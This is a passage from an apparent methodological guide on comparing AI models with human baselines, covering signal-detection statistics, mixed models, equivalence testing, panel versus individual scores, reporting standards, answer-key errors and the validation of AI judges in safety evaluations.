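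**Related items.** Ten rewordings of one harmful reply should not be counted as ten independent items. In a reading test called DROP, 9,622 questions share 588 passages. Evan Miller found that accounting for this grouping made the standard error about three times as large as the ordinary formula gives. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) warns that the usual adjustment for such groups still gives standard errors that are too small when a test draws on only a few sources. If every item in a category comes from one source, no analysis of those items can show how much the result would have changed with another source.

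**People also answer the same item inconsistently.** Alvarez and Konkle showed every picture twice and found that up to 69% of the variance in a person's single answers was noise. They calculate that if a person's accuracy on a picture is 75%, measuring it to within 5 percentage points would take 300 repetitions. No one could see a picture that many times without remembering it. Averaging across people works much better. The group's average accuracy on each picture correlated at .94 between the two showings, and simulations suggested that 20 to 40 people are enough to rank items by difficulty consistently.

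Tasks without a single right answer may need more people per item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) finds that results look less significant once the analysis allows for differences between raters. Collecting more responses per item was an efficient way to offset this, particularly for measures that compare the full distribution of ratings instead of the average.

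The number of people needed also depends on who they are meant to represent. The first term in the formula applies if the twelve reviewers stand for professional reviewers in general, but it drops out if they are the company's whole review team, because then they are not a sample from a larger group.

Some studies give a single story to hundreds of people and run a model on it hundreds of times. This can measure precisely how both respond to that story, but not how they respond to stories of that kind, because a study with one item can't estimate how much the gap varies between items. In the example above, the gap on a single item would typically differ from the average gap by 30 points.

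Even a large body of psychology research can rest on too few items. Research on the "risky shift", the idea that groups take bigger risks than individuals, relied almost entirely on one set of scenarios, which researchers later found to be highly unrepresentative. Lie detection studies have a similar problem, because some people look dishonest whether or not they are lying. In a study with one liar and one honest speaker, the result may depend mostly on how honest each of them looks.

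*Physion* (Bear, Wang and colleagues, 2021) avoided most of these problems. It tested whether people and computer-vision models can predict that two objects will touch, using eight kinds of scene, such as falling dominoes and draped cloth. Each kind had 150 videos, half ending in contact, and 100 people watched all 150, before exclusions for failed attention checks. Each person therefore judged 75 signal items (contact) and 75 noise items (no contact), enough to estimate a d′ of 1.5 with a standard error of about .23. Because everyone saw the same videos, an analysis could also separate differences between people from differences between videos.

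### Mixed models

A mixed model (a statistical method, not a kind of AI) estimates these sources of variation together. For a yes-or-no test it can take the form

probability that judge j says "signal" to item i = Φ(d′ⱼ × sᵢ − cⱼ + vᵢ)

where sᵢ is +½ for a signal item and −½ for a noise item. Each judge has their own d′ and c, and vᵢ is how far item i attracts the answer "signal" from everybody, whichever kind it is. Without vᵢ, the formula gives the ordinary hit and false-alarm rates. The software assumes that the values for people and items come from bell curves, and estimates the centre and width of each curve from all the answers at once.

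To compare an AI model with people, evaluators add a term for the difference between its d′ and the human average. They should also let item effects differ between the AI and people. Otherwise, the analysis will treat their disagreements about particular items as trial-to-trial noise and understate the uncertainty in the estimated difference.

*A Tutorial for Deception Detection Analysis* (Zloteanu and Vuorre, 2024) uses data simulated from a real experiment. The data cover 106 people who each judged the same 40 videos, half of which contained lies. The mixed model puts average d′ at almost exactly zero, with a 95% interval from −0.35 to 0.38. Treating the 4,240 judgments as independent would give an interval of about ±0.08, nearly five times narrower.

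The small number of videos is a more likely cause of the wide interval than differences between judges, the explanation Zloteanu and Vuorre give. With 106 judges, d′ would have to vary between people with a standard deviation of about 1.9 to produce an interval that wide, which is hard to believe when the average is zero. If the videos are the cause, adding another hundred of them would narrow the interval, which recruiting another hundred people would hardly do.

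Mixed models also help when each person judges only a few items. Calculating d′ separately for each person works badly when many people have a hit or false-alarm rate of 0 or 1. *The Statistical Costs of Two-Step Signal Detection Analyses* reports simulations in which this approach, even with the usual corrections, gave biased estimates of both d′ and c and produced too many false positives. Mixed models gave nearly unbiased estimates and detected more of the real differences, because they use everyone's answers to estimate each person's d′ and c. This pulls extreme estimates based on few answers towards the group average.

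Mixed models require more assumptions than simpler methods. In NIST's comparison of 22 language models, they gave narrower intervals for generalized accuracy, but those intervals are trustworthy only if the mixed model is well specified. Testing a single AI model also can't show how results vary across AI models, whatever the analysis. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) fitted a mixed model to 29,923 results from 54 AI models and 13 scaffolds, the software that lets an AI model use tools and take actions. It treats how well an AI model works with a particular scaffold as a separate source of variation that can change a ranking, so a comparison made with one scaffold may not hold for another.

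### Showing that two judges are equally good

A finding of "no significant difference" between AI and people does not show that the two are equal, though many papers report this result and readers take it that way. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of diagnostic performance comparison*, which covers 83 studies of generative AI published up to June 2024, found no significant difference between the models and physicians overall (p = .10). That result is consistent with equality, but also with a real difference that the analysis failed to detect.

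An equivalence test requires evidence for a claim of parity. Evaluators first choose a margin, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out that the model is worse than people by more than the margin and the other to rule out that it is better by more than that. At the 5% level, this is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval for the difference lies within the margin. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026), which applies the method to smaller copies of language models, says researchers must declare the margin in advance. Otherwise they could widen it until their result passed.

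Suppose the flagging team wants to show that the model's accuracy is within 5 points of one reviewer's on the same 200 replies. Both are right about 80% of the time, and their scores have a correlation of .5. The standard error of the difference is 2.8 points, so the 90% interval extends 4.7 points either side of the observed difference. The model could pass only if it and the reviewer got exactly the same number right, because any difference would push the interval past the 5-point margin. For an 80% chance of passing when the two are equally accurate, the team would need about 550 replies. To show that their d′ values are within 0.3 of each other, using separate items for each judge, the team would need about 740 items of each kind per judge.

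A difference can also be statistically significant and still fall within the equivalence margin. *NOLLI* (2026) compared models' scores on English and Korean versions of the same types of puzzle, with a margin of 10 percentage points. Twelve models passed the equivalence test, and four of them also scored significantly differently in the two languages, by at most 4.8 points.

The margin is hard to justify. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that, and also reported results for margins of 5 and 7. Zloteanu and Vuorre use 0.1 units of d′ in their tutorial but call the choice arbitrary. Disagreement between raters is a questionable guide in safety work, where a difference too small for raters to notice may still do harm when a model handles millions of cases. The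 flagging team could instead base the margin on how many more harmful replies it would let the model miss. If the model and the reviewer are both neutral judges, a margin of 0.3 in d′ would allow the model to miss up to 47 more of every 1,000 harmful replies than a reviewer with a d′ of 1.5.

If the team only wants to replace its reviewers, it can drop one of the two tests, because it doesn't mind the model being better. For a danger threshold, evaluators instead need to rule out that the model is above the experts' level. A small study that finds the model "not significantly better than experts" has not ruled this out.

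### Rates of 0 and 1

Standard errors based on the bell curve are misleading when a score is perfect. A model that answers all 20 questions correctly has an estimated standard error of zero, as if its accuracy were certain. But a model with a true accuracy of 83% would also get all 20 right about once in 40 tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against bell-curve standard errors for tests with fewer than a few hundred items.

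Rates of exactly 0 or 1 distort d′ even more, because z is infinite at those values. *Deepfake Synthesis vs. Detection* (Hasan, Saha and colleagues, 2026), which compares people with deepfake detectors, shows how large the effect can be. In the study, 271 people each watched 20 silent five-second clips from a pool of 320, with 40 real clips and 40 from each of seven categories of deepfake. They rated each clip from "definitely computer generated" to "definitely taken by camera", and the researchers averaged the ratings for each clip. The paper reports a mean human d′ of 7.01, compared with 1.18 for the best of ten automatic detectors.

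A neutral judge with a d′ of 7 would make about two mistakes in 10,000 judgments. The human ratings missed 29% of the fakes.

The figure can be recalculated from the published rates for one generator, TPSMM. The averaged ratings correctly identified 67.5% of its fakes, or 27 out of 40. Every clip they marked as fake was fake, so there were no false alarms on the 40 real clips. The hit rate has a z of 0.45, so the published d′ of 6.82 requires a false-alarm rate with a z of −6.36, which is one in ten billion. The calculation evidently replaced zero with this tiny number to avoid an infinite d′. The same substitution explains why MesoNet, a detector that called every clip fake, received a c of −6.36. Hasan and colleagues describe that value as implausible, but all seven human d′ values include the same 6.36.

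The choice of this tiny number largely determines the answer.

| False-alarm rate used in place of zero | Recalculated d′ for people on TPSMM |
|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 9.7 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ (matches the published value) | 6.8 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 |
| Log-linear correction | 2.7 |

The log-linear correction adds 0.5 to the number of hits and false alarms and 1 to the number of trials behind each rate, which here makes the hit rate 27.5/41 and the false-alarm rate 0.5/41, or 1.2%. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared it with the common alternative of replacing only rates of exactly 0 or 1, with 1/(2N) or 1 − 1/(2N) respectively, where N is the number of trials behind the rate. In his simulations the log-linear correction was usually less biased and always underestimated d′, whereas the alternative could err in either direction. Evaluators should apply the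 log-linear correction to every judge, including those without extreme rates.

Both corrections give a d′ of about 2.7 for TPSMM, but neither adds the missing information. A judge with a long-run false-alarm rate of 8.8% would have a 2.5% chance of making no false alarms on 40 clips, and that rate would put d′ at only 1.8. The 40 real clips were also 20 videos at two resolutions, so they provide less evidence than 40 separate videos would. Hautus suggests collecting graded ratings, which usually make a correction unnecessary. Hasan and colleagues collected such ratings, and the human AUC for TPSMM was .904. If the two distributions are bell curves of equal width, this AUC implies a d′ of about 1.85, while a d′ of 6.82 would imply an AUC above .999999.

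### One person against a panel

Even the corrected 2.7 describes a panel of about 17 people, not one person, yet it is compared with individual detectors. The 271 participants rated 20 clips each, which gives about 17 ratings for each of the 320 clips if the clips were spread evenly.

When people's errors are independent, averaging n ratings divides the standard deviation of the noise by √n but leaves the gap between the mean ratings of real and fake clips unchanged. The panel's d′ is then √n times that of one person, so a d′ of 2.7 for a panel of 17 implies a d′ of about .65 for a typical individual.

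That is a lower estimate, because people's errors are seldom independent. If a real clip has odd lighting, many people will suspect it, and averaging does not remove a mistake that everyone shares. If the errors of any two people have a correlation of r, then

one person's d′ = panel's d′ × √[(1 + (n − 1)r)/n]

With an r of .3, an individual's d′ would be about 1.6. These recalculations give only a rough range because they assume equally able raters and normally distributed evidence. The range is too wide to show whether a typical person is better than RECCE, the detector with the highest d′ on TPSMM (1.37 after the log-linear correction). A typical person would beat it only if r were above about .2. A mixed model fitted to the roughly 5,400 individual ratings could estimate one person's performance, even though each participant probably saw only two or three real clips.

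Averaging across readers can make a human baseline too low or too high. Averaging the hit and false-alarm rates of readers with different criteria lowers the human d′, while averaging their ratings of each item before scoring usually raises it.

A panel is a reasonable baseline if a panel will judge the replies in practice. Suppose each reviewer has an 80% chance of flagging any given harmful reply and a 20% chance of flagging any given harmless one, and reviewers err independently. A majority vote of three would catch about 90% of the harmful replies and wrongly flag about 10% of the harmless ones, which raises d′ from 1.68 to 2.5. A model that matched one reviewer would therefore score well below the panel. But if the company has only one person read each reply, the panel is a higher standard than its present process meets.

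The team could also run the model three times on each reply and take a majority vote. This would reduce the effect of answers that change from run to run, but it would not correct an error the model makes every time. Three reviewers with different backgrounds are more likely to correct one another's errors.

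## Reviews and reporting standards: who the humans were and how they were tested

Even a precise human score means little to readers who don't know who took the test and under what conditions. Romero and colleagues cite a review of human baselines that found studies using small convenience samples, giving people and models different sets of questions, and reporting results with no measure of uncertainty.

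### Which people to test

Burnell and colleagues propose a representative sample of educated adults because schooling and adult life develop much of what people need for real-world tasks. For each of ten faculties, such as memory and reasoning, evaluators would report the share of the sample that a system outperforms. They could then say, for example, that a system reasons better than 70% of educated adults.

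A claim about all ten faculties at once is easier to misread. Burnell and colleagues hold that a system above the median on every faculty matches at least half of the sample. That is true of each faculty separately, but a system that scored at the median on every faculty would still lose to most people on at least one. If the faculties were unrelated, it would lose to all but about one person in 1,000. If every two faculties had a correlation of .5, it would lose to ten people in 11.

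Romero and colleagues would anchor scales to the whole world's population instead. They start with questions from school surveys and adult reasoning tests for which the share of right answers is public. A language model reads a description of the people who took the test and estimates what share of the world's population would answer correctly, allowing for age, schooling, health and language. The question's difficulty is then

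level = −log_B(p)

where p is the estimated share and B is the base of the scale. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and a question that one in 100 can answer is at level 2.

To check the method, they predicted a full sample's results from those of a subgroup, and they report low errors for the best version. But their main error measures are in percentage points, and on a logarithmic scale the same error matters far more for hard questions. A five-point error changes the level by 0.05 when 45% is mistaken for 50%, but by 0.78 when 1% is mistaken for 6%. The checks also cover only populations that took the tests, so a claim that "one person in 100 worldwide could do this" relies on a language model's estimate for everyone else.

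Claims about expert performance require data from experts, but McCaslin and colleagues warn that "expert" can describe many kinds of people. In a sample report they invented to illustrate good practice, microbiologists average 71.2% on questions about modifying pathogens and 58.3% on questions about delivery. Scoring experts only on questions in their own field can therefore raise the baseline considerably.

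On a broad test, this choice also changes what the model is compared with. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 research problems from across theoretical physics in *TheoPhysEval*, and doubt that any one physicist could attempt more than a fraction of them. A baseline that took each answer from a specialist in that problem's area would measure the profession's combined ability, and a model could score below it while still outscoring every individual physicist.

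### Small panels and best attempts

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested how well models plan AI experiments and interpret the results in *TasteVal*. They recruited 24 researchers who had recently worked at places such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford, and assigned at least two to each of eight tasks. They paid each researcher to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours first. The researchers and models then had the same computing budget and the same AI agent to write their code, but the researchers could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results.

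The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the expert baseline's score in less than half the computing time (a ratio of 2.3, 95% interval 1.15 to 4.37). The baseline for each task was the best human attempt, while the model's figure was an average over six runs.

This difference favours the people. The higher of two scores equals their average plus half the gap between them. If both scores come from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the gap has a standard deviation of √2 and an average size of 2/√π, so

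expected best of two = ½ × 2/√π = 1/√π ≈ .56

The best of two attempts is, on average, .56 standard deviations above the mean. If each researcher did one task, there were on average three attempts per task, and the best of three is on average .85 standard deviations above the mean. A model exactly as good as these experts would beat the best of three in only one run in four.

This makes the Opus 5.5 result more impressive, but results close to parity are harder to interpret. Opus 4.8 reached 0.84 times the expert baseline and could still be better than a typical expert in the group.

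Although the experts and the models had equal computing budgets, an expert's attempt cost $9,123 on average, mostly in salary, while a run of Opus 5.5 cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn point out that models might do much better with as much money as the people had.

*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) has a much smaller human baseline. Two participants each built AI agents for seven business tasks, such as checking invoices and handling airline bookings, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use Claude Code, Anthropic's coding software, running Opus 4.8, the same model they were compared with.

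Averaged over the seven tasks, the people scored .58 and the model scored .54. Comparing a person using Opus 4.8 with Opus 4.8 alone might show what the person adds, but two people are too few to distinguish a gain of .04 from no gain. The software also differed, because the model worked in the researchers' own program instead of Claude Code. On the benchmark's main measure, a newer model, Opus 5, scored 59% in Claude Code and 45% in that program.

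In interviews with a simulated customer who revealed details only when asked, people drew out 83% of the requirements, compared with 59% for Opus 4.8, which is a clearer sign of what people contributed.

The comparison also excludes the model's failed builds, which count as zero in the benchmark's main results. This is partly fair, because the people could check for connection faults before submitting. But a company deciding whether to rely on the model would need to know how often its builds fail.

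### Time, tools and pay

STREAM, the reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, is meant to make such choices visible. When a company uses a human baseline, its report must at least include:

- the number of people and their qualifications, with the specific fields of any experts
- suitable summary statistics for their scores
- how long they had and what resources they could use.

For full credit, the company must also describe how it recruited people and any bias this may have caused, the uncertainty in their scores, and any important differences between the human and AI tests. It must explain how it motivated people and how long they spent on a typical question. A company with no human baseline must justify leaving it out and offer another comparison, such as a threshold set by a panel of experts. McCaslin and colleagues caution against always using a stronger model as the comparison,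 because each new model could look acceptable beside the last while the absolute danger rises.

STREAM assesses the quality of the reporting, not the quality of the test. A company could get full marks for a baseline of two people with AI help if it disclosed the details. Disclosure is still useful, since readers of *AppSci-Bench* can spot the problem with its baseline only because Srivastava and colleagues described the participants' tools.

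Testing people and models under identical conditions is not always fair. McCaslin and colleagues note, citing *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance* (Cowley, Natter and colleagues, 2022), that tests designed for models may need a new interface before people can use them comfortably. Taking tools away from people to match the model can also be unfair. Without their written guidelines, reviewers would partly be tested on memory, so the flagging team should put the guidelines in the model's prompt instead.

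Evaluators who are unsure how much a tool matters can test with and without it. Chandra and colleagues did this for web search. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of the 50 physics problems with search and 46 without it. A human baseline could also include both conditions.

Pay can change people's criterion as well as their effort. Suppose the flagging team pays reviewers a bonus for each right answer. A quarter of the replies are harmful, so a reviewer with a d′ of 1.68 would earn the most with a c of about .65. That reviewer would catch only 57% of harmful replies, compared with 80% at a neutral criterion. If the team doesn't give the model the same scoring rule, the model may appear better at catching harm because of the reviewers' bonus. Penalizing a missed harmful reply three times as heavily as a false alarm would bring the best c back to zero.

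### Participants who answer with AI

Online participants can also use AI without permission. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) ran the same five-minute survey on two recruitment platforms, with about 50 people on each. All were in the United States and had approval ratings above 98%. The study's detection rules flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 83.7% on Amazon Mechanical Turk as using language models. On Mechanical Turk, 40.8% of participants also had closely related internet addresses, which may mean some were working together.

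This kind of contamination pulls the human score towards the AI's. Suppose people get 70% right on their own, a model gets 90%, and some participants copy that model's answers. If 8% do so, the measured human score rises to 71.6%. If 83.7% do so, it rises to 86.7%, and the gap shrinks from 20 points to about three. If participants copy from a stronger model than the one being tested, people could even appear to outperform the tested model. In a study of whether models judge as people do, the copied answers would make models look more human-like.

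Removing suspected cheats is only a partial remedy. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) describes behaviour ranging from getting AI help with tedious questions to handing a whole study to an agent that operates the browser. Automated classifiers, behavioural signs and participants' own reports gave different estimates of how common this is. Also, if a detector misclassifies careful, fluent answers as AI text, it will remove some of the best participants and lower the baseline. The flagging team can avoid most of these problems by testing its own reviewers under supervision.

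### Performance and competence

Even an honest sample tested under reasonable conditions may score differently from a model for reasons unrelated to ability. Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, asks how to tell whether such a difference is deep or superficial, and borrows the distinction between competence and performance from cognitive science. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* defines competence as the internal knowledge behind a capacity, and performance as the observable behaviour of a system using it. Task demands, such as an awkward way of answering, can lower performance without reducing competence.

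Almost any failure can be excused by blaming the test. The distinction is more useful when researchers name a specific obstacle, remove it and test again. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) gives an example.

In earlier research, Ullman and colleagues cropped and blurred photographs step by step until fewer than half of viewers could recognize the object. The small reduction that crossed this threshold lowered the share of people who were right by 71 percentage points. On the same crops, computer-vision models' recognition fell by only 14 points. They concluded that the models lacked features and processes critical for recognition.

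But those crops were at the limit of human recognition. Funke and colleagues used a similar search to find the smallest crops that a neural network could recognize, and the network's recognition then fell by 99 points. Another team had seen the reverse pattern, in which crops near a network's limit produced a fairly large drop for the network and a small one for people. The original difference came largely from whose limit the researchers used to choose the pictures.

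The 99 is the change in the probability the network gave to the right answer, while the 71 is the change in the share of people who were right, so the two are not quite the same measure. The experiment shows that a network can also have a sharp limit, but not that its limit is sharper than people's.

Aligning conditions is one of five points on Funke and colleagues' checklist. Researchers should also isolate the property they want to compare, avoid treating one way of solving a task as the only way, test whether a finding holds in other settings, and guard against seeing everything from a human point of view.

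Another of their experiments shows why high scores need the same scrutiny as low ones. A network trained to tell closed outlines from open ones was right 99.95% of the time, compared with 88% for people, even though people had the easier task of choosing between two images. But the network fell to near chance when the researchers changed the width or colour of the lines, so its high score did not show that it had learned the idea of a closed shape. People did just as well with white lines as with black ones. A second network that could use only small patches of each image still reached almost 90%, apparently by detecting short line segments with loose ends. The flagging team could run a similar check by rewording or reformatting some harmful replies to see whether the model and the reviewers still recognize them.

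### Mistakes in the answer key

Experts usually write the answer key, and when they make a mistake, correct answers can be marked wrong. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of Astra's physics answers wrong, but when they consulted the specialists who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. After the specialists corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

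Suppose five of the 50 solutions had stayed wrong. A model that solved every problem correctly would score 45. A physicist who solved 42 of the 45 problems with correct solutions, and made the same mistake as the specialist on four of the other five, would score 46 and appear better than the model.

No physicists took this test for comparison, and the claim that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less is an estimate. The closest thing to a human result is the errors in the original solutions. Specialists, some of whom had used AI tools, wrote those solutions for problems they had supplied themselves.

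Wrong labels cause similar errors in yes-or-no tests. A judge with a hit rate of 95% and a false-alarm rate of 5% has a d′ of 3.29, while one with rates of 80% and 20% has a d′ of 1.68. If a tenth of the replies labelled harmful are really harmless, and a tenth of those labelled harmless are really harmful, the measured values fall to 2.16 and 1.29. The better judge loses 1.13 and the weaker one only 0.39, so the measured gap is little more than half the true one.

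Such errors have greatly distorted some published scores. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had faculty members and graduate researchers audit six physics benchmarks. On the three that used public questions, they examined 152 apparent failures and blamed the model for only four. The others came from faulty questions, wrong solutions or bad grading. In one case, the automatic grader gave no credit for P/(3√6) because the official answer was written as the equivalent √6P/18.

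GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the physics questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of difficult expert-written questions, rose from 47.3% to 78.7% after corrections. The second score covers only 116 of the original 202 questions, because the auditors excluded the rest. On four of the six benchmarks, including this one, the auditors examined only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol had failed on every attempt. They would have missed cases where the model matched a wrong solution, so the corrected scores may be somewhat too high.

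A fairer audit would also include a random sample of the questions that the model got right, and the auditors would not know which answers came from the model. Evaluators would apply every correction to both the model's and the humans' scores. The flagging team could ask its specialists to re-examine replies on which the model or most reviewers disagreed with the key, mixed with replies on which the model and all the reviewers matched the key.

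### Testing people together with AI

In *Position*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluators should ask how much more a person can achieve with an AI system than without it, instead of focusing on whether AI beats people. Benchmarks steer development, they reason, so tests that reward beating people encourage companies to build AI that replaces people. They want evaluators to measure the quality of the work, as well as what people learn, whether they rely on the AI to the right degree, and how well the person and the AI recover from misunderstandings.

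There is evidence that an AI system's score alone is a poor guide to how well people perform when working with it. Kulveit and colleagues cite work in which a system became less useful to a team as its own accuracy improved, because people found it harder to predict when it would be wrong. In a study of creative writing, non-experts came close to expert quality when a language model commented on their drafts, but experts did worse when the model wrote the draft for them. A team's score therefore depends on who the people are and how they divide the work with the AI, so it is harder to generalize than a score for the model alone.

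The main practical objection is that people are slower and more expensive to test than software. Kulveit and colleagues suggest first screening models on their own, then using simulated people to refine the design, and finally testing real people when a system is close to release. They admit that simulated people probably underrepresent human biases, tiredness and variety.

They don't want to abandon tests of AI alone, which answer a different question. A self-driving car needs such a test because it has to drive safely by itself for long periods. Team tests also need solo baselines, because a team that gets 85% right has gained nothing in accuracy over an AI that gets 88% right by itself.

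If the flagging team plans to show reviewers the model's verdicts, it could have each reviewer judge some replies alone and others with the verdict visible. It would assign replies to the two conditions at random, show no reviewer the same reply twice, and score the model alone on all the replies. The team could then see whether reviewers correct the model's mistakes or copy them, and whether reviewers who see the verdicts catch more harmful replies than the model alone at the same false-alarm rate.

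## Safety evaluations in practice

Safety tests produce far more answers than experts can read, so evaluators often have an AI model grade them. To justify this, they usually show that the AI judge agrees with human experts. How good the judge looks depends on which kind of agreement they measure.

### Agreement with a consensus

Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, checked the AI judge in VERA-MH, a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. Six clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations on five aspects of safety, with three clinicians rating each conversation. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect), was .77 among the clinicians and .81 between the judge and the clinicians' consensus, which was the rating that at least two of the three gave.

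Bentley and colleagues don't claim that the judge is better than a clinician, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion from the two figures. Suppose three experts and a model label answers safe or unsafe. Each is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

.9² + .1² = 82%

The majority of the three experts is right 97.2% of the time, so the model agrees with the majority

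.9 × .972 + .1 × .028 = 88%

of the time. The model is no better than any of the experts. It gains six points because a consensus contains fewer errors than one person's answers. The experts gain even more from the same comparison. Each of them agrees with the majority 91% of the time, since their own vote helps to decide it.

In the VERA-MH study, the three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, split two to one in 113, and all differed in one. On average, any two of them agreed 83% of the time. If errors are independent, a fourth clinician of the same quality would match the consensus about 89% of the time, which corresponds to an alpha of roughly .85. The judge's alpha of .81 is a little lower, but 90 conversations are too few to draw a firm conclusion from the difference.

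Agreeing with the consensus was also almost the same as agreeing with the psychologist who had read the conversation. One of the study's two psychologists was always among the three raters, and the other two raters outvoted the psychologist in only seven of the 113 splits.

### Agreement with individual experts

A fairer method compares the judge with each expert separately, and the experts with one another. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), a test for undesirable behaviour in AI models, does this. Its judge agreed with individual annotators 86.7% of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. The paper concludes that the judge is about as consistent with people as people are with each other. But the figure for agreement between annotators comes from only 90 comparisons. By a rough calculation, the judge's true agreement rate could be from ten percentage points below the human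 rate to six points above it.

*Chain of Risk* (2026) used three annotators and 80 samples, and found that AI judges agreed with people at least as much as people agreed with each other on every measure. This result is more impressive than a high score against a consensus. If a judge is right 95% of the time and each person is right 90% of the time, the judge will agree with each person 86% of the time, while two people will agree with each other 82% of the time.

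A judge can agree with experts more often than they agree with each other just because its threshold for calling an answer harmful falls between theirs. Suppose two experts are equally good at telling harmful answers from harmless ones (d′ = 1.5), but one is reluctant to call answers harmful (c = 0.75) and the other does so readily (c = −0.75). If half the answers are harmful and the raters' errors are independent, the two experts agree only 50% of the time, while a neutral judge (c = 0) with the same d′ agrees with each of them 62% of the time. Evaluators can check for this by reporting how often each rater flagged an answer.

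AI judges can also do clearly worse than people. In *EmbodiSafety*, Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had two experts grade 400 safety decisions that AI models had made for robots. The experts agreed on 99% of them and settled the rest by discussion. Five AI judges matched the experts' final grades between 85% and 94% of the time. Comparing the judges with this consensus gave them almost no advantage, because the experts hardly ever differed. The judges' false-positive rates ranged from 4.5% to 13.7%.

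### When most answers get the same label

Two judges who each call 95% of answers helpful, completely at random, will agree on 90.5% of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) shows how much correcting for chance can lower measured agreement. AI judges rating the helpfulness of answers about one kind of misuse gave the same label 91% to 93% of the time, but their kappas were only about .23 to .35.

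A high hit rate can mislead in the same way. *MHSafeEval* (2026) tests whether AI counsellors give harmful responses, and it describes its judge as reliably detecting the responses that experts consider harmful. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Reference | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct rejections | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A | 75 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 91% | 56% |
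| Expert B | 63 | 4 | 14 | 9 | 94% | 61% |

The judge flagged more than half of the responses that each expert considered harmless. It agreed with expert A 86.8% of the time, but a judge that labeled every response harmful would have agreed 90% of the time. With the log-linear correction, its d′ is about 1.2 against either expert, and its c is −0.7 or −0.9, depending on the expert. So the judge can tell harmful responses from harmless ones to some extent, but much of its high hit rate comes from a bias toward labeling responses harmful. The false-alarm rates are rough estimates because expert A considered only nine responses harmless.

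### A judge with a different scale

An early version of the VERA-MH judge rated chatbots more leniently than clinicians did. According to the *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025), 88% of the judge's ratings were "best practice", compared with 46% of the clinicians' ratings. Clinicians rated 7% of chatbot behaviour as actively damaging, a category the judge never used.

*FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured such a difference on two scales, each from 0 to 100. The paper presents a framework for testing how far AI models could help someone misuse chemistry or biology. Three experts scored 50 conversations in which another AI pressed a model for dangerous help, and 50 answers to questions with possible harmful uses. The main judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4o-mini, scored the same material.

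| What the score measures | Experts' mean | Judge's mean | Gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How well the model resisted pressure | 58.7 | 82.5 | +23.8 | .78 |
| How harmful the answer was | 42.0 | 60.4 | +18.4 | .63 |

The judge gives higher numbers than the experts on both scales, whatever they measure. It therefore seems lenient from the safety ratings in the first row alone, and strict from the harm ratings in the second row alone.

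The judge and the experts could rank every conversation identically and still disagree about which ones pass. If a company required a resistance score of 70, the average conversation would pass on the judge's score and fail on the experts' scores. This disagreement could be mistaken for poor judgment, but a different pass mark for the judge would remove it. Subtracting 24 points from each of the judge's scores would not be enough, because the gap was 17 points for conversations the judge rated safe and 40 points for those it rated unsafe.

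Jin and colleagues therefore use the judge only to rank models, which is sensible, but its rankings also differ from the experts'. The experts' agreement, measured as an intraclass correlation (the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the items), was .91 for resistance and .85 for harmfulness. The scores of another expert like these three should correlate with their average at about .94 and .90, compared with .78 and .63 for the judge. The judge's figures are rank correlations, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the judge was worse than an expert at telling the items apart, as well as using a different scale.

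The paper also states that a judge cannot track the experts' consensus more closely than the experts track each other. This is mistaken. In the 82% and 88% example, a perfect judge could reach correlations of about .98 and .97 with the experts' average.

A judge's scale can depend on which model it is grading. GPT-4o-mini rated answers from GPT models 7.9 points more harmful than the average of five other AI judges, but rated answers from other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points more harmful. The twelve models' average harmfulness scores varied by only 8.6 points, so an extra five or six points for one company's models could change their ranking.

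### Choosing the judge and the experts

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) found that the results of a test of medical AI changed with the choice of judge. Afrasyab, a physician, deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 health conversations. A safe reply would ask for the missing details or express uncertainty. Four AI models replied, and the same four then graded all the replies.

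GPT-5.5 rated its own replies overconfident 14% of the time, the second-best result of the four models. The other three judges rated them overconfident 30% of the time, which moved GPT-5.5 to third place. Part of the difference arose because GPT-5.5 was the most lenient judge overall. After an adjustment for this, it still favoured its own replies by about 10 points, but with 50 conversations this difference could be due to chance.

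Two independent clinicians also graded 50 of the replies without knowing which model had written them. The stricter clinician found 24 of the 50 overconfident. The next table treats that clinician's verdicts as correct and applies the log-linear correction to every row.

| Judge | Hits (of 24) | False alarms (of 26) | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7 | 1 | 1.07 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8 | 2 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
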